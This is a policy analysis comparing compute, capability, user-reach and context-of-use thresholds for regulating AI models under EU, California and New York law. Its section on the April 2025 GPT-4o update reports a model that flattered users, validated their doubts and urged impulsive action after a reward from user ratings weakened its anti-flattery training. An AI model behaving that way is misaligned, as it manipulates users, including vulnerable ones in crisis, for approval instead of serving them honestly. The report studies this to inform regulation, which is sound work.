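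The last row illustrates the usual objection to company-based rules, which is that they can miss small organisations that build hugely influential and potentially risky models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls general thresholds for developers "generally undesirable" for this reason, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. It also shares Bommasani's concern that such a rule could catch a huge company from another industry. Both tests in the table correctly exclude the bank, but they miss the maker of the open-weight model.

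Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, and that only five to ten American firms make them. Caputo (2025) also notes that training ever larger models has required scarce resources, which lets regulators concentrate on big companies. But Caputo saw growing evidence that this period was ending. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that company-based rules would not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, and that they have no very good answer to this problem. California's legislators likewise wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may require another law.

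High spending is therefore a reasonable criterion for dangers that appear first in the most advanced models, but it doesn't address the concern about influence. A cheap model can become popular and spread its biases to millions of people even if its developer never spends $1 billion.

### Protecting a job applicant or a teenager

Regulating applications clearly helps job applicants, because an employer must obey discrimination law from the first CV it screens, whoever made the model and however few people use the tool. But if ten employers reject an applicant because of the same fault in the same model, the applicant may have to complain about each employer, and none of them can repair the fault. A teenager who confides in a general chatbot has less protection, since no employer, doctor or bank is involved. Legislators would have to regulate that use specifically, as California has done for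 companion chatbots.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act do very little for either of them. Both laws define catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits certain crimes without human supervision, or escapes control. Unfair rejections don't qualify, and neither would a thousand separate cases in which a chatbot encouraged a teenager to self-harm. The law firm Fisher Phillips contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws, which deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception.

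A company-based law could go further by requiring each large developer to report how all its models treat children, including in products that other firms build on them. The developer could not avoid this duty by replacing one model with several smaller ones. But the law would still not cover a small firm that ran a companion app for 200,000 children on someone else's model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's definition of a frontier developer excludes companies that only use or build on other developers' models.

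A legislature could combine the two approaches, using rules for applications to protect people such as applicants and teenagers, and rules for companies to prevent catastrophes. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, support using different criteria for different policies, because discrimination involves different systems and companies from the risks of frontier models. A combined approach might still need a threshold for models, as in California and New York, which use 10^26 operations to decide which companies are frontier developers.

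## Do computing power and capability predict harm to people?

Rules based on training compute can predict harm only if models trained with more compute are more capable and more capable models do more harm. Researchers know much more about the first condition, because benchmark scores are easy to collect, while people rarely record which model was involved when someone gets hurt.

### Hooker's critique

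Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) is the best-known case against these rules, which she called "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her main evidence was that small models often beat much larger ones. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 easily outperformed the 180-billion-parameter Falcon. On a public leaderboard of open-weight models, a growing number of large models scored below the best small one. Hooker attributed this to cleaner training data and better training methods.

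These comparisons are weaker than they look because they compare parameters, and compute also depends on the amount of training data. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters as the small Llama 3, but its developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta used about 15 trillion. By the usual formula, Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and Llama 3 took 7.2 × 10^23, a ratio of about five. The example still supports Hooker, since Falcon performed worse despite using more compute, but Falcon was also the older model.

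Hooker accepted that scale can make some harms worse. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text, and they memorise more rare details from their training data, which can expose private information. But researchers found both effects in models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP, and no legislature had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over any other figure. Hooker proposed a threshold that moves as models change, and an index that combines several measures.

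She also objected to the priorities behind the thresholds. In July 2024 no model in public use had reached the 10^26 FLOP threshold in President Biden's executive order, so the order was aimed at future dangers while existing models were already causing problems. Cohere (2024), the AI developer whose research lab Hooker headed, warned policymakers that thresholds could draw resources away from addressing these near-term risks.

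A year after the critique, Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, still found "a clear lack of consensus" among researchers about thresholds. Most of Hooker's data concern the link between compute and performance, and they provide much less evidence about whether better performance leads to harm.

### How many models are above the EU's threshold

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It lists another 22 that it believes are below the threshold but can't rule out. The newest models in this count date from mid-2025, so the number today is almost certainly higher. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts training runs, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from V3, as one model. A regulator that counted every version separately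 would get a larger number.

Many of the estimates are rough. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 as high-precision and gives no figure for eight. It considers the most speculative entries in its wider database accurate only to within a factor of 30. Where a developer has published too little, Epoch often estimates compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size can put a model in the wrong tier. Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25.

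Someone has to check the computing power figures that providers report. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the UK had all relied on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of verifying them.

The list is also strange if the aim is to find the models that affect the most people. It includes both GPT-4o, which hundreds of millions of people used through ChatGPT, and Metabrain, a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco. It contains three video generators but no image generators or biology models.

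The number of models in this tier will probably grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. In May 2025 Epoch projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, assuming that the largest training runs would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. It projected about 10 in its conservative scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one.

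### How closely compute tracks capability

Epoch's method of estimating a model's compute from its test scores also provides good evidence for compute thresholds. The estimates were accurate to within a factor of about two, even though the models tested differed more than fiftyfold in compute, so compute and test scores must be closely related. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was near the frontier, similarly pointed out that the leading language models had consistently been those with the most training compute.

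But Epoch compared only models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, and it left out reasoning models. Compute therefore ranks models well by capability if they are of a similar age and type. A legal threshold has to work for all models, and three common techniques weaken the connection between compute and capability.

**Reasoning at the time of use.** A model can give better answers if it generates a long chain of reasoning or makes several attempts. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) describes a common pattern in which each tenfold increase in the compute used to answer adds about the same number of points to a model's accuracy. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters uses about 7 × 10^13 operations for a 500-token answer and 7 × 10^15 for one with 50,000 tokens of reasoning.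 If each tenfold increase added ten points, that hundredfold increase would raise the model's accuracy from, say, 40 to 60 percent without changing its training compute.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that neither the AI Act's threshold nor the one in Biden's order accounted for the compute a model uses when it runs. He suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length.

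In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher". Suppose a teacher with 200 billion parameters, trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, generates a trillion tokens for a student with 8 billion parameters.

| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher writes the text | 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^12 | 4.0 × 10^23 |
| Student trains on it | 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^12 | 4.8 × 10^22 |
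| Total | | about 4.5 × 10^23 |

Recital 111 of the AI Act includes both steps but does not mention the teacher's own training. The compute counted for the student is less than a twentieth of the threshold. The student will normally lack some of the teacher's abilities, but a regulator can't tell which from the compute figure.

**Further training of an existing model.** In 2026 a team at Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax software, continued training the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the final run at under $450,000 and of the whole project at about $40 million, most of it for reusable research and engineering. The model's average score across the team's benchmarks rose from 73.0 to 78.5, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 75.7 and one point behind Claude Opus 4.8. Its coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9.

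The change most relevant to the model's users was on a test of political neutrality, where its score rose from 51.5 to 97.3. Political slant is one of the main harms that supporters of reach-based tiers worry about, and a training run that used comparatively little computing power nearly eliminated it on that test. Someone could presumably use the same kind of training to add a slant.

Both versions are also probably below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Qwen3.5-397B uses 17 billion of its parameters for each token, so its developer would have needed about 98 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, more than six times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.

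### Whether more capable models do more harm

The best evidence for capability tiers concerns serious misuse. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model in October 2026 was about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier. A regulator that tests the leading closed models can therefore learn of a dangerous hacking ability about half a year before anyone can download a model that has it. The AI agents that broke into outside organisations in 2026 also came from leading developers. Heim and Koessler propose using compute only to choose which models to test, and it can be useful for that even though it is a poor measure of harm.

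So far, however, harm to the public has not visibly risen with capability. Epoch and the polling company Ipsos surveyed American adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable rise in the share who had experienced cyber incidents since the launch of Claude Fable 5. This is weak evidence that the model is safe, because the survey covered only a few months, and a survey of individuals misses most attacks on companies and cannot rule out a later disaster. Safeguards may also have prevented some harm. If so, harm is harder to predict from capability, because two equally capable models can do very different amounts of damage if only one has good safeguards.

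There is more evidence of harm from small models. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, analysed over 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed for a given benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri then estimated the computing power needed for campaigns of disinformation, fraud and sexual extortion, and concluded that consumer hardware would be enough for nearly all of them. Puri acknowledges that no one has fully proved that such small models would work well enough for this. But DeepNude, an app that made fake nude images, ran on a lightweight model, and copies of it still contribute to sexual extortion.

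Regulators can't solve this simply by lowering the limit. Puri found that ordinary work, such as transcribing customer calls and predicting protein structures, needed more computing power than the harmful campaigns. Lowering the limit would therefore disrupt many businesses and universities before it stopped the campaigns.

Image generators show that a model can become better at deceiving people without exceeding the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch reports that Americans correctly identified 71 percent of AI-generated images from early versions of Midjourney, but only 54 percent of those from models released since 2025, which is close to guessing. Epoch's search in mid-2025 found no image generator above the threshold.

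Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, writing for Aspen Digital, object more broadly that general-purpose models can cause misinformation, bias, loss of privacy and loss of jobs at any level of compute. They also question the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which requires it to perform its tasks "competently". They point out that incompetence in people is often a reason for regulation. For some harms, less capable models may even be riskier, which is the reverse of what the law assumes. For example, a model that is bad at medicine will give more wrong advice about drug doses than a good one, as long as people trust both equally.

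### A protein model below the threshold

ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's amino-acid sequence, three-dimensional structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. This can help researchers develop medicines and vaccines. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) warns that it could also help someone develop a biological weapon, and argues that the EU should place it in the upper tier.

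They divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They based their ratings on ESM3's documentation and have not tested them experimentally. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real danger. ESM3 therefore poses a plausible risk that the threshold misses, but no one has shown that it has harmed anybody.

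Qureshi and colleagues give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the EU's threshold. They attribute this figure to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. That is probably a mistake, because the usual formula gives only 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for a model that size trained on the 771 billion tokens they report. The figure more likely belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters.

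The difference matters because anyone can download the smallest version, while the larger ones are available only through the developer's own service, which filters requests for safety. The largest ESM3 would have exceeded the 10^23 FLOP threshold for biological models in Biden's order. Training the downloadable version took only about a fifteenth of that threshold, so even a compute threshold designed for biology would have missed the version that is easiest to misuse.

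In principle, the Commission could designate ESM3 for the upper tier regardless of the compute threshold, since Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of input and output to consider. But that tier is only for general-purpose models. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a model has normally taken more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text, whereas ESM3 generates proteins. The guidelines allow exceptions, but they give models of physical systems as an example of models too narrow to qualify.

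Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. The Commission could fix this most quickly by interpreting "general-purpose" more broadly and designating ESM3, preferably while revising the guidelines. Legislators could also amend the Act to let the Commission designate a dangerous specialised model directly. That seems cleaner, because the Commission would not have to classify a protein model as general-purpose.

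### The flattery update and users in crisis

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and, by OpenAI's account, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI thought several training changes had combined to cause the problem, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened another reward that limited flattery. The results of the usual tests had looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery.

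About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. Epoch estimates GPT-4o's training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold with or without the update. The update would have had to use 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP to raise that figure by 1 percent.

Classifying models by reach or context would not have detected the change either, because ChatGPT had much the same users and uses before and after the update. Any of these rules could have put GPT-4o in the upper tier, but only a test for flattery could have distinguished the two versions. OpenAI has not published an estimate of how many people the update harmed, so only the change in the model's behaviour is certain.

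Six months later the company published figures that give an idea of how many people such behaviour could affect. It estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that month:

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people

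800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people

Some people may be in both groups, so adding the totals would count them twice. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that small differences in method can change the results considerably. If its software wrongly flagged only one user in 2,000, 400,000 of the 1.2 million would be false alarms.

The figures do not show that ChatGPT caused any of these crises. Many of these people would have been suicidal even if they had never used a chatbot, and some probably turned to it because they were already in trouble. ChatGPT's answers may have helped some of them and made others worse. To separate these effects, OpenAI would have to compare similar people who used different versions of ChatGPT, or none, and its estimates include no such comparison. If 0.150 percent of people using one version and 0.165 percent of people using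 another were in crisis a month later, the difference across 800 million users would be 120,000 people.

They do show how much the size of these groups depends on the number of users. At the same rate, a chatbot with 100,000 weekly users would have 150 people in the first group, even if it ran on the same model. Alongside these figures, OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 had raised its share of acceptable answers in a set of difficult conversations about suicide from 77 to 91 percent, which cut the unacceptable ones by more than half. This is further evidence that behaviour can change without a new model.

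### Four models under four rules

The four invented models below show how much the choice of rule matters. Under the compute rule, a model is in the upper tier if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The capability rule requires either a score of at least 150 on a general index or dangerous ability in one field, such as biology or hacking. The reach rule requires 45 million monthly users in the EU, the threshold in the Digital Services Act. The context rule requires a model to affect at least 100,000 people a year in hiring, medicine or conversations with children.

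| | Unreleased frontier model | Weak but popular chatbot | Small biology model | Mid-size open-weight model in hiring tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^24 |
| General index | 160 | 120 | Not applicable | 130 |
| Dangerous ability | Hacking | None | Biology | None |
| Monthly users in the EU | None outside the company | 50 million | 4,000 | 2,000 recruiters |
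| People affected in a listed setting | None | 3 million children | None | 1 million job applicants a year |
| **Compute rule** | Upper | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| **Capability rule** | Upper | Lower | Upper | Lower |
| **Reach rule** | Lower | Upper | Lower | Lower |
| **Context rule** | Lower | Upper | Lower | Upper |

The compute rule covers the dangers of the frontier model, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and can do so before release if the law applies that early. It misses the chatbot's harm to children, discrimination by the hiring tools and possible misuse of the biology model. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP would bring in the chatbot and the hiring model, along with many harmless ones, but the biology model's training compute would still be more than a hundred times below the threshold.

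The capability rule also covers the biology model, but only because the rule sets a separate limit for each dangerous field. With the general index alone, it would give the same results as the compute rule. A regulator would also need a way to find out that the biology model exists, since its size would not attract attention. The rule misses hiring bias and the chatbot's bad advice, and a better version of the chatbot could enter the tier just as its advice improved.

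The reach rule covers the chatbot and the small effects that add up across its 50 million users. It misses the hiring model because it counts recruiters, not applicants. The frontier model would enter the tier if its developer released it and 45 million people in the EU began using it, but by then someone could have used it for an attack.

The context rule is the only one that protects the job applicants, and it would still cover the chatbot if the chatbot had one-tenth as many users. Its weakness is that people can misuse a model outside the listed settings. Adding laboratories to the list would not help much, because the biology model has only 4,000 users and the people at risk from a weapon would never appear in the model's usage data.

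Each of the four models meets at least one of the rules, so a law that required only that would put all four in the upper tier. A law that required a model to pass both the compute and reach tests would put none of them there.

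## Can a model's impact be measured?

Rules based on reach or context need figures that regulators mostly don't have, such as how many people in the EU use a given model and what they use it for. In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Röttger and colleagues argue that small biases add up across millions of users. They also worked out how a regulator could count those users.

### How the count would work

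The scheme counts only people who use a model directly, such as someone who types a question into a chatbot or a programmer whose software sends the model requests. It does not count someone whose email passes through a spam filter built on the model. Röttger and colleagues leave such people out because nearly every internet user comes across the output of the major models, so a count that included them would not help to tell those models apart.

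The duty to report would fall on hosts, meaning organisations that make a model available to users. The developer is often one of them. Others include cloud companies that sell access to the model and start-ups that run an open-weight model on their own servers. Each month, a host would report up to three numbers for every general-purpose model it offers:

- registered users who sent the model more than N requests through an app or website;
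- IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) from which unregistered users sent more than N requests;
- customers who sent more than N requests through an API, a connection that lets other software use the model.

The study does not fix N. It suggests a number above one, to leave out people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. The choice can change the count considerably. If ten million people use a chatbot in a month, and four million of them send exactly two requests while the rest send more, the count is ten million when N is one and six million when N is two.

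IP addresses give a rougher figure than registered accounts, because one person may connect from several places and a whole office may share one address. For APIs, the study's preferred measure is the number of customers, because one customer can create many access keys and send many requests.

Hosts would submit the figures in a simple file with one line per model, and the regulator would add up each model's figures across hosts. A host would have to report only if its models' combined users exceeded a threshold, probably in the thousands. Röttger and colleagues expect this would cover hundreds of hosts. A model's reach would count towards systemic risk only if its total passed a much higher threshold, probably in the millions. Setting either threshold well requires data, so they suggest collecting reports for several months before any duties depend on them.

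They also rejected two methods that would not need the hosts' cooperation. One was a survey, which would fail because the AI Act classifies models, and people who know that they use ChatGPT rarely know which model answers them. The regulator would also have to repeat a large survey across the member states about once a month.

The other method was to use public signs of popularity, such as downloads, Google searches and news coverage. None of these shows how many people in the EU used a model in a given month, or when use has fallen again. Download counts can understate or overstate use. A company may download an open-weight model once and serve three million people with it, while an automated testing system may download the same model thousands of times without serving anyone.

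The study does not settle whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand these reports. This is a serious gap, because many hosts only offer access to other companies' models, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models apply mainly to the companies that develop those models.

### One model in three places

In this invented example, people can use a model through its developer's app, a cloud company's API or a language-learning product. The cloud company's 20,001 customers for the model are 20,000 programmers who use it themselves and the company that makes the language-learning product.

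| Where people use the model | Number reported | People who actually use it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's app, registered users | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Developer's app, IP addresses | 400,000 | 250,000 |
| Cloud company's API | 20,001 | 20,000 |
| Language-learning product | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000, of whom 300,000 also use the developer's app |
| **Total** | **5,420,001** | **4,970,000** |

If only the developer and the cloud company reported, the total would be 3,420,001. The maker of the language-learning product would count as one user, even though two million people use the model through it. The regulator would miss the 1.7 million of those people who do not also use the developer's app, and they make up just over a third of the model's users.

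The scheme corrects this by making the product's maker report as well, but the total is then about 9 percent too high. It counts 300,000 people twice, treats some people with several IP addresses as several users, and still includes the product's maker as an API customer. If the threshold were five million, the reported total would exceed it even though the actual number of users would not. Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to have a negligible effect overall. They have no data on how many people use the same model in several places, but an error of this size matters only for models close to the threshold.

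Small products could be a bigger problem. If hosts with fewer than 5,000 users do not have to report, a product with 3,000 users is not counted, and a thousand such products would leave out up to three million people. According to the study, a few large hosts are likely to serve most users. If so, the gap would be small for most models, but it could be large for a model that reaches people mainly through specialised business tools.

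A product's maker would also have to know and declare which model the product uses, as Stanford CRFM proposed for high-risk systems. Naming the model may not be precise enough, since the study calls for separate figures for each version. If a developer had nine million users spread evenly over three versions, it would exceed a threshold of five million only if the regulator added the versions together.

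### ChatGPT and the 45 million threshold

The user threshold in the Digital Services Act is the closest thing to a real trial of this idea. Platforms and search engines have had to publish their EU user numbers every six months since February 2023, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission reminds online platforms and search engines of obligation*. Those with at least 45 million monthly users, about a tenth of the EU's population, can be designated for the strictest duties. Under Article 33, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a service loses this designation after a full year below the threshold.

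OpenAI publishes a figure for ChatGPT's search function. The two earliest numbers below come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* help page.

| Period ending | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
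| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

In the spring of 2025, ChatGPT search was just below the threshold of 45 million users. It probably passed that number soon afterwards, since the next average was almost three times as high, but the public learned this only in October. A count published twice a year can be badly out of date for a product that grows this fast.

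OpenAI disclosed the figure of 120.4 million in October 2025, and the Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026. Nobody seems to have disputed the number during those ten months. Stanciuc points out that if OpenAI appealed, it would be contesting a decision based largely on its own figures.

The Commission spent the time deciding what kind of service ChatGPT was. In October 2025 its spokesman said officials would have to consider language models "case-by-case", GDN Online reported. By late April 2026 OpenAI had announced its next figure and the Commission was still deciding, according to Brandstätter (2026) in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*.

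The difficulty is that the Digital Services Act governs intermediaries, which handle material that other people produce. It defines a search engine as an intermediary that lets people enter queries to search, in principle, all websites, and that returns results in any format. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argues that ChatGPT fits this definition because the law does not require a list of links. A Commission source gave Agence Europe a similar reason, that ChatGPT can send users to a website if they ask. The source added that the answer would have been different for a chatbot inside a social network, such as Grok.

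But ChatGPT writes its own answers, often without searching the web. João Pedro Quintais, a law professor quoted in The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, describes it as a hybrid that resembles a search engine, a platform and a publisher of its own content. The Act has no category for publishers of their own content. The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform, like a social network. As The Next Web notes, platforms are generally not liable for what their users upload, so that label might have suggested that OpenAI merely hosts ChatGPT's answers.

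The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks from illegal content, and risks to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. It must repeat the assessment every year, and before it launches features likely to have a critical effect on these risks. It will also need independent audits and a public archive of advertisements. Fines can reach 6 percent of global turnover. OpenAI must comply within four months of notification, a deadline the Commission gives as "by January 2027".

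It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. The Next Web, drawing on reporting by Politico, expects them to exclude most conversations. The duties should apply when a user asks who is standing in a local election, but may not when the user goes on to discuss whom to vote for. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see a wider scope, because they think the decision does not separate ChatGPT's functions and the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. The Commission had not published the text of the decision by early November, so outsiders can't yet tell who is right. The answer matters for teenagers who confide in ChatGPT. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told Politico that the Act's strongest duties do not cover emotional dependency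 on the chatbot.

The user figure also covers only people who use ChatGPT's search function, who Vermeulen and Lemoine say are "only a slice" of its users in the EU. That was enough to show that ChatGPT had passed 45 million users, but it is little help in measuring the reach of any one model, because ChatGPT uses several models and OpenAI's count leaves out people who use the same models through other companies' products. The Commission classified a service, and the law did not require it to find out which models the service used.

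Counting was easy in this case partly because ChatGPT had more than three times the threshold number of users. For services nearer the threshold, the result can depend on the method. The European Commission's list of designated services gives two figures for LinkedIn, 45.2 million logged-in users and 132.5 million visits by people who were not logged in. It also gives two for the fashion retailer Zalando, 74.5 million for retail and 26.8 million for content from third parties, which is well below the threshold. WhatsApp is on the list because of one feature, its public Channels, which had 51.7 million users, according to PPC Land (2026).

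Companies calculate these numbers themselves, although the Commission reserves the right to question their methods. Verfassungsblog cites an estimate that compliance can cost a large platform €260 million a year. A company close to the threshold therefore has a strong reason to choose the method that gives the lower number.

The designation may also help outsiders measure harm, because it gives vetted researchers a right to request data from OpenAI for studies of systemic risk. They could, for example, compare what ChatGPT tells different users about the same election. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the research group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. But PPC Land reports that Germany's regulator had received only eight applications for such access by the end of 2025, and that the applicants had withdrawn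 six of them.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI published its EU figure because the law required it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined what developers disclose about their flagship models more generally. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, and the average score was 40.69. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use the models, and the models' impact.

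Public information is therefore poor for both compute-based and impact-based rules. Outsiders can still often estimate compute, but Röttger and colleagues consider usage "very difficult, if not impossible" for third parties to reconstruct.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall exaggerates how much more secretive companies became, because the researchers had changed the indicators and made several stricter. Some companies did stop disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 percent to 30 percent in a year, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

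Twelve of the indicators cover usage and impact. They include how much people use the model, in which countries and for what purposes. They also include the developer's five main products that use the model, each product's monthly active users, and the five main products that other companies have built on it. A regulator with all this information could make a fair estimate of the model's reach. One indicator calls for an assessment of the model's benefits, but none covers how old the users are, how many people the model affects without their using it, or whether it has harmed anyone. A company could therefore get full marks on these indicators without disclosing anything about its model's harms.

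IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM's score suggests that companies can disclose far more than most do, although IBM sells mainly to businesses and may find disclosure easier than the maker of a popular chatbot would. DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose open-weight models are among the most influential, scored 32 and 26. Wan and colleagues do not expect market pressure to improve disclosure on many of these topics, and think governments should consider intervening.

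### People and uses that are hard to count

Under the Joint Research Centre scheme, a regulator could still count the users of an open-weight model by adding up reports from its hosts. The developer usually can't see who runs the model, but each host can see its own users. The count works if hosts agree on which model they are offering. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model and renames it might report it as a separate model, which would make the original's total too low.

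Röttger and colleagues leave out individuals who run a model only for themselves. They doubt that such use would add much to a total in the millions, and they think it impractical to make individuals report it. This is reasonable for bias, since a model that one person runs at home influences only that person. It works less well for deliberate misuse, because someone who runs an open-weight model at home to produce disinformation may reach a million readers, and the scheme would count neither the operator nor the readers. Apps that run a small model entirely on the user's phone could also go uncounted, because no request reaches a server and the app's maker may not know how often people use the model.

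The scheme also treats every indirect effect alike. It leaves out a rejected job applicant for the same reason as someone who scrolls past an AI-generated advertisement. But an employer can easily find out how many applicants its software ranked, while nobody knows how many people saw the advertisement and forgot it. A regulator could therefore include the people a system makes decisions about without having to include every internet user.

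Röttger and colleagues also set aside the context of use, assuming that a regulator cannot know anything about what people discuss with a model. That seems too pessimistic, since OpenAI has estimated the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning. Developers can sort conversations by subject and publish the totals, and one of the transparency indicators covers this kind of data.

Such sorting intrudes on users' privacy. To count users who are ill, a company has to search their conversations for signs of illness, which creates health data about people who may never have agreed to it. The AI Act's new Article 4a allows the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but it probably doesn't cover counting ill users to place a model in a tier. Once the data exist, the company might also want to use them commercially. PPC Land notes that the Digital Services Act bans advertising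 based on profiles that use sensitive data, and advertising based on any profiling if the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. These bans don't stop a platform from collecting the data.

A company that avoids learning its users' ages can also be penalised. The UK's data protection authority fined Reddit £14.47 million over its handling of children's data, partly because of weak age checks, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Reddit has appealed. Having less data can also make unfair treatment harder to find. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes research in which gains in privacy reduced fairness, and finds that no standardised data exist for tracking either over time.

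For large groups, a regulator could avoid most of the loss of privacy by surveying a sample of users. Users who may not know which model they use can name the app, and the host can identify the model. Suppose a host reports ten million users for a chatbot, and 6 percent of a random sample of 2,000 are under 18. The chatbot would then have about 600,000 users under 18, with a margin of error of roughly 100,000. That estimate is precise enough to show that the chatbot exceeds a threshold of 100,000 children, and only 2,000 people would have had to give their age.

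Sampling works much less well for small groups, including the users most at risk. If 0.15 percent of users are in a suicidal crisis, a sample of 2,000 would include about three of them, and they might not say so. To count them, the regulator would need a far larger survey, or the company would have to analyse everyone's conversations, which would intrude on users' privacy.

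## Can impact be known before harm is done?

Even a perfect count of a model's users would come too late for some of the upper tier's duties, because no one can count the users until the public has access. A developer chooses the training data before training starts, has to protect the model's parameters from the day they exist, and should test for dangerous abilities before release.

### When each quantity becomes known

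*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* uses the term "determination time" for the point at which a regulator can measure a quantity. That point comes much earlier for compute than for impact.

| Stage | Compute | Capability | Impact | Duties that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Good estimate from planned parameters and tokens | Rough forecast from earlier models | Distribution plans only | Choosing and checking training data |
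| Pre-training | Running total | Early tests of unfinished versions | None | Protecting the parameters |
| Further training and testing | Nearly final | Test results, with gaps | Accidents only | Containing the model, testing for dangerous abilities |
| Internal use | Final, unless training resumes | Experience from staff as well as tests | Effects inside the company, and accidents | Monitoring, limits on access |
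| Release | Final | Results of every test the developer chose to run | First users | Safeguards, information for other companies |
| Wide use | Unchanged | New uses and tools reveal more | User counts and some visible harms | Incident reports, audits, corrections |

According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and the AI Act's duties apply throughout that lifecycle. A provider that later releases a model therefore has duties before the model has users. That period can last months. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 six months before the public did, according to Pistillo's *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

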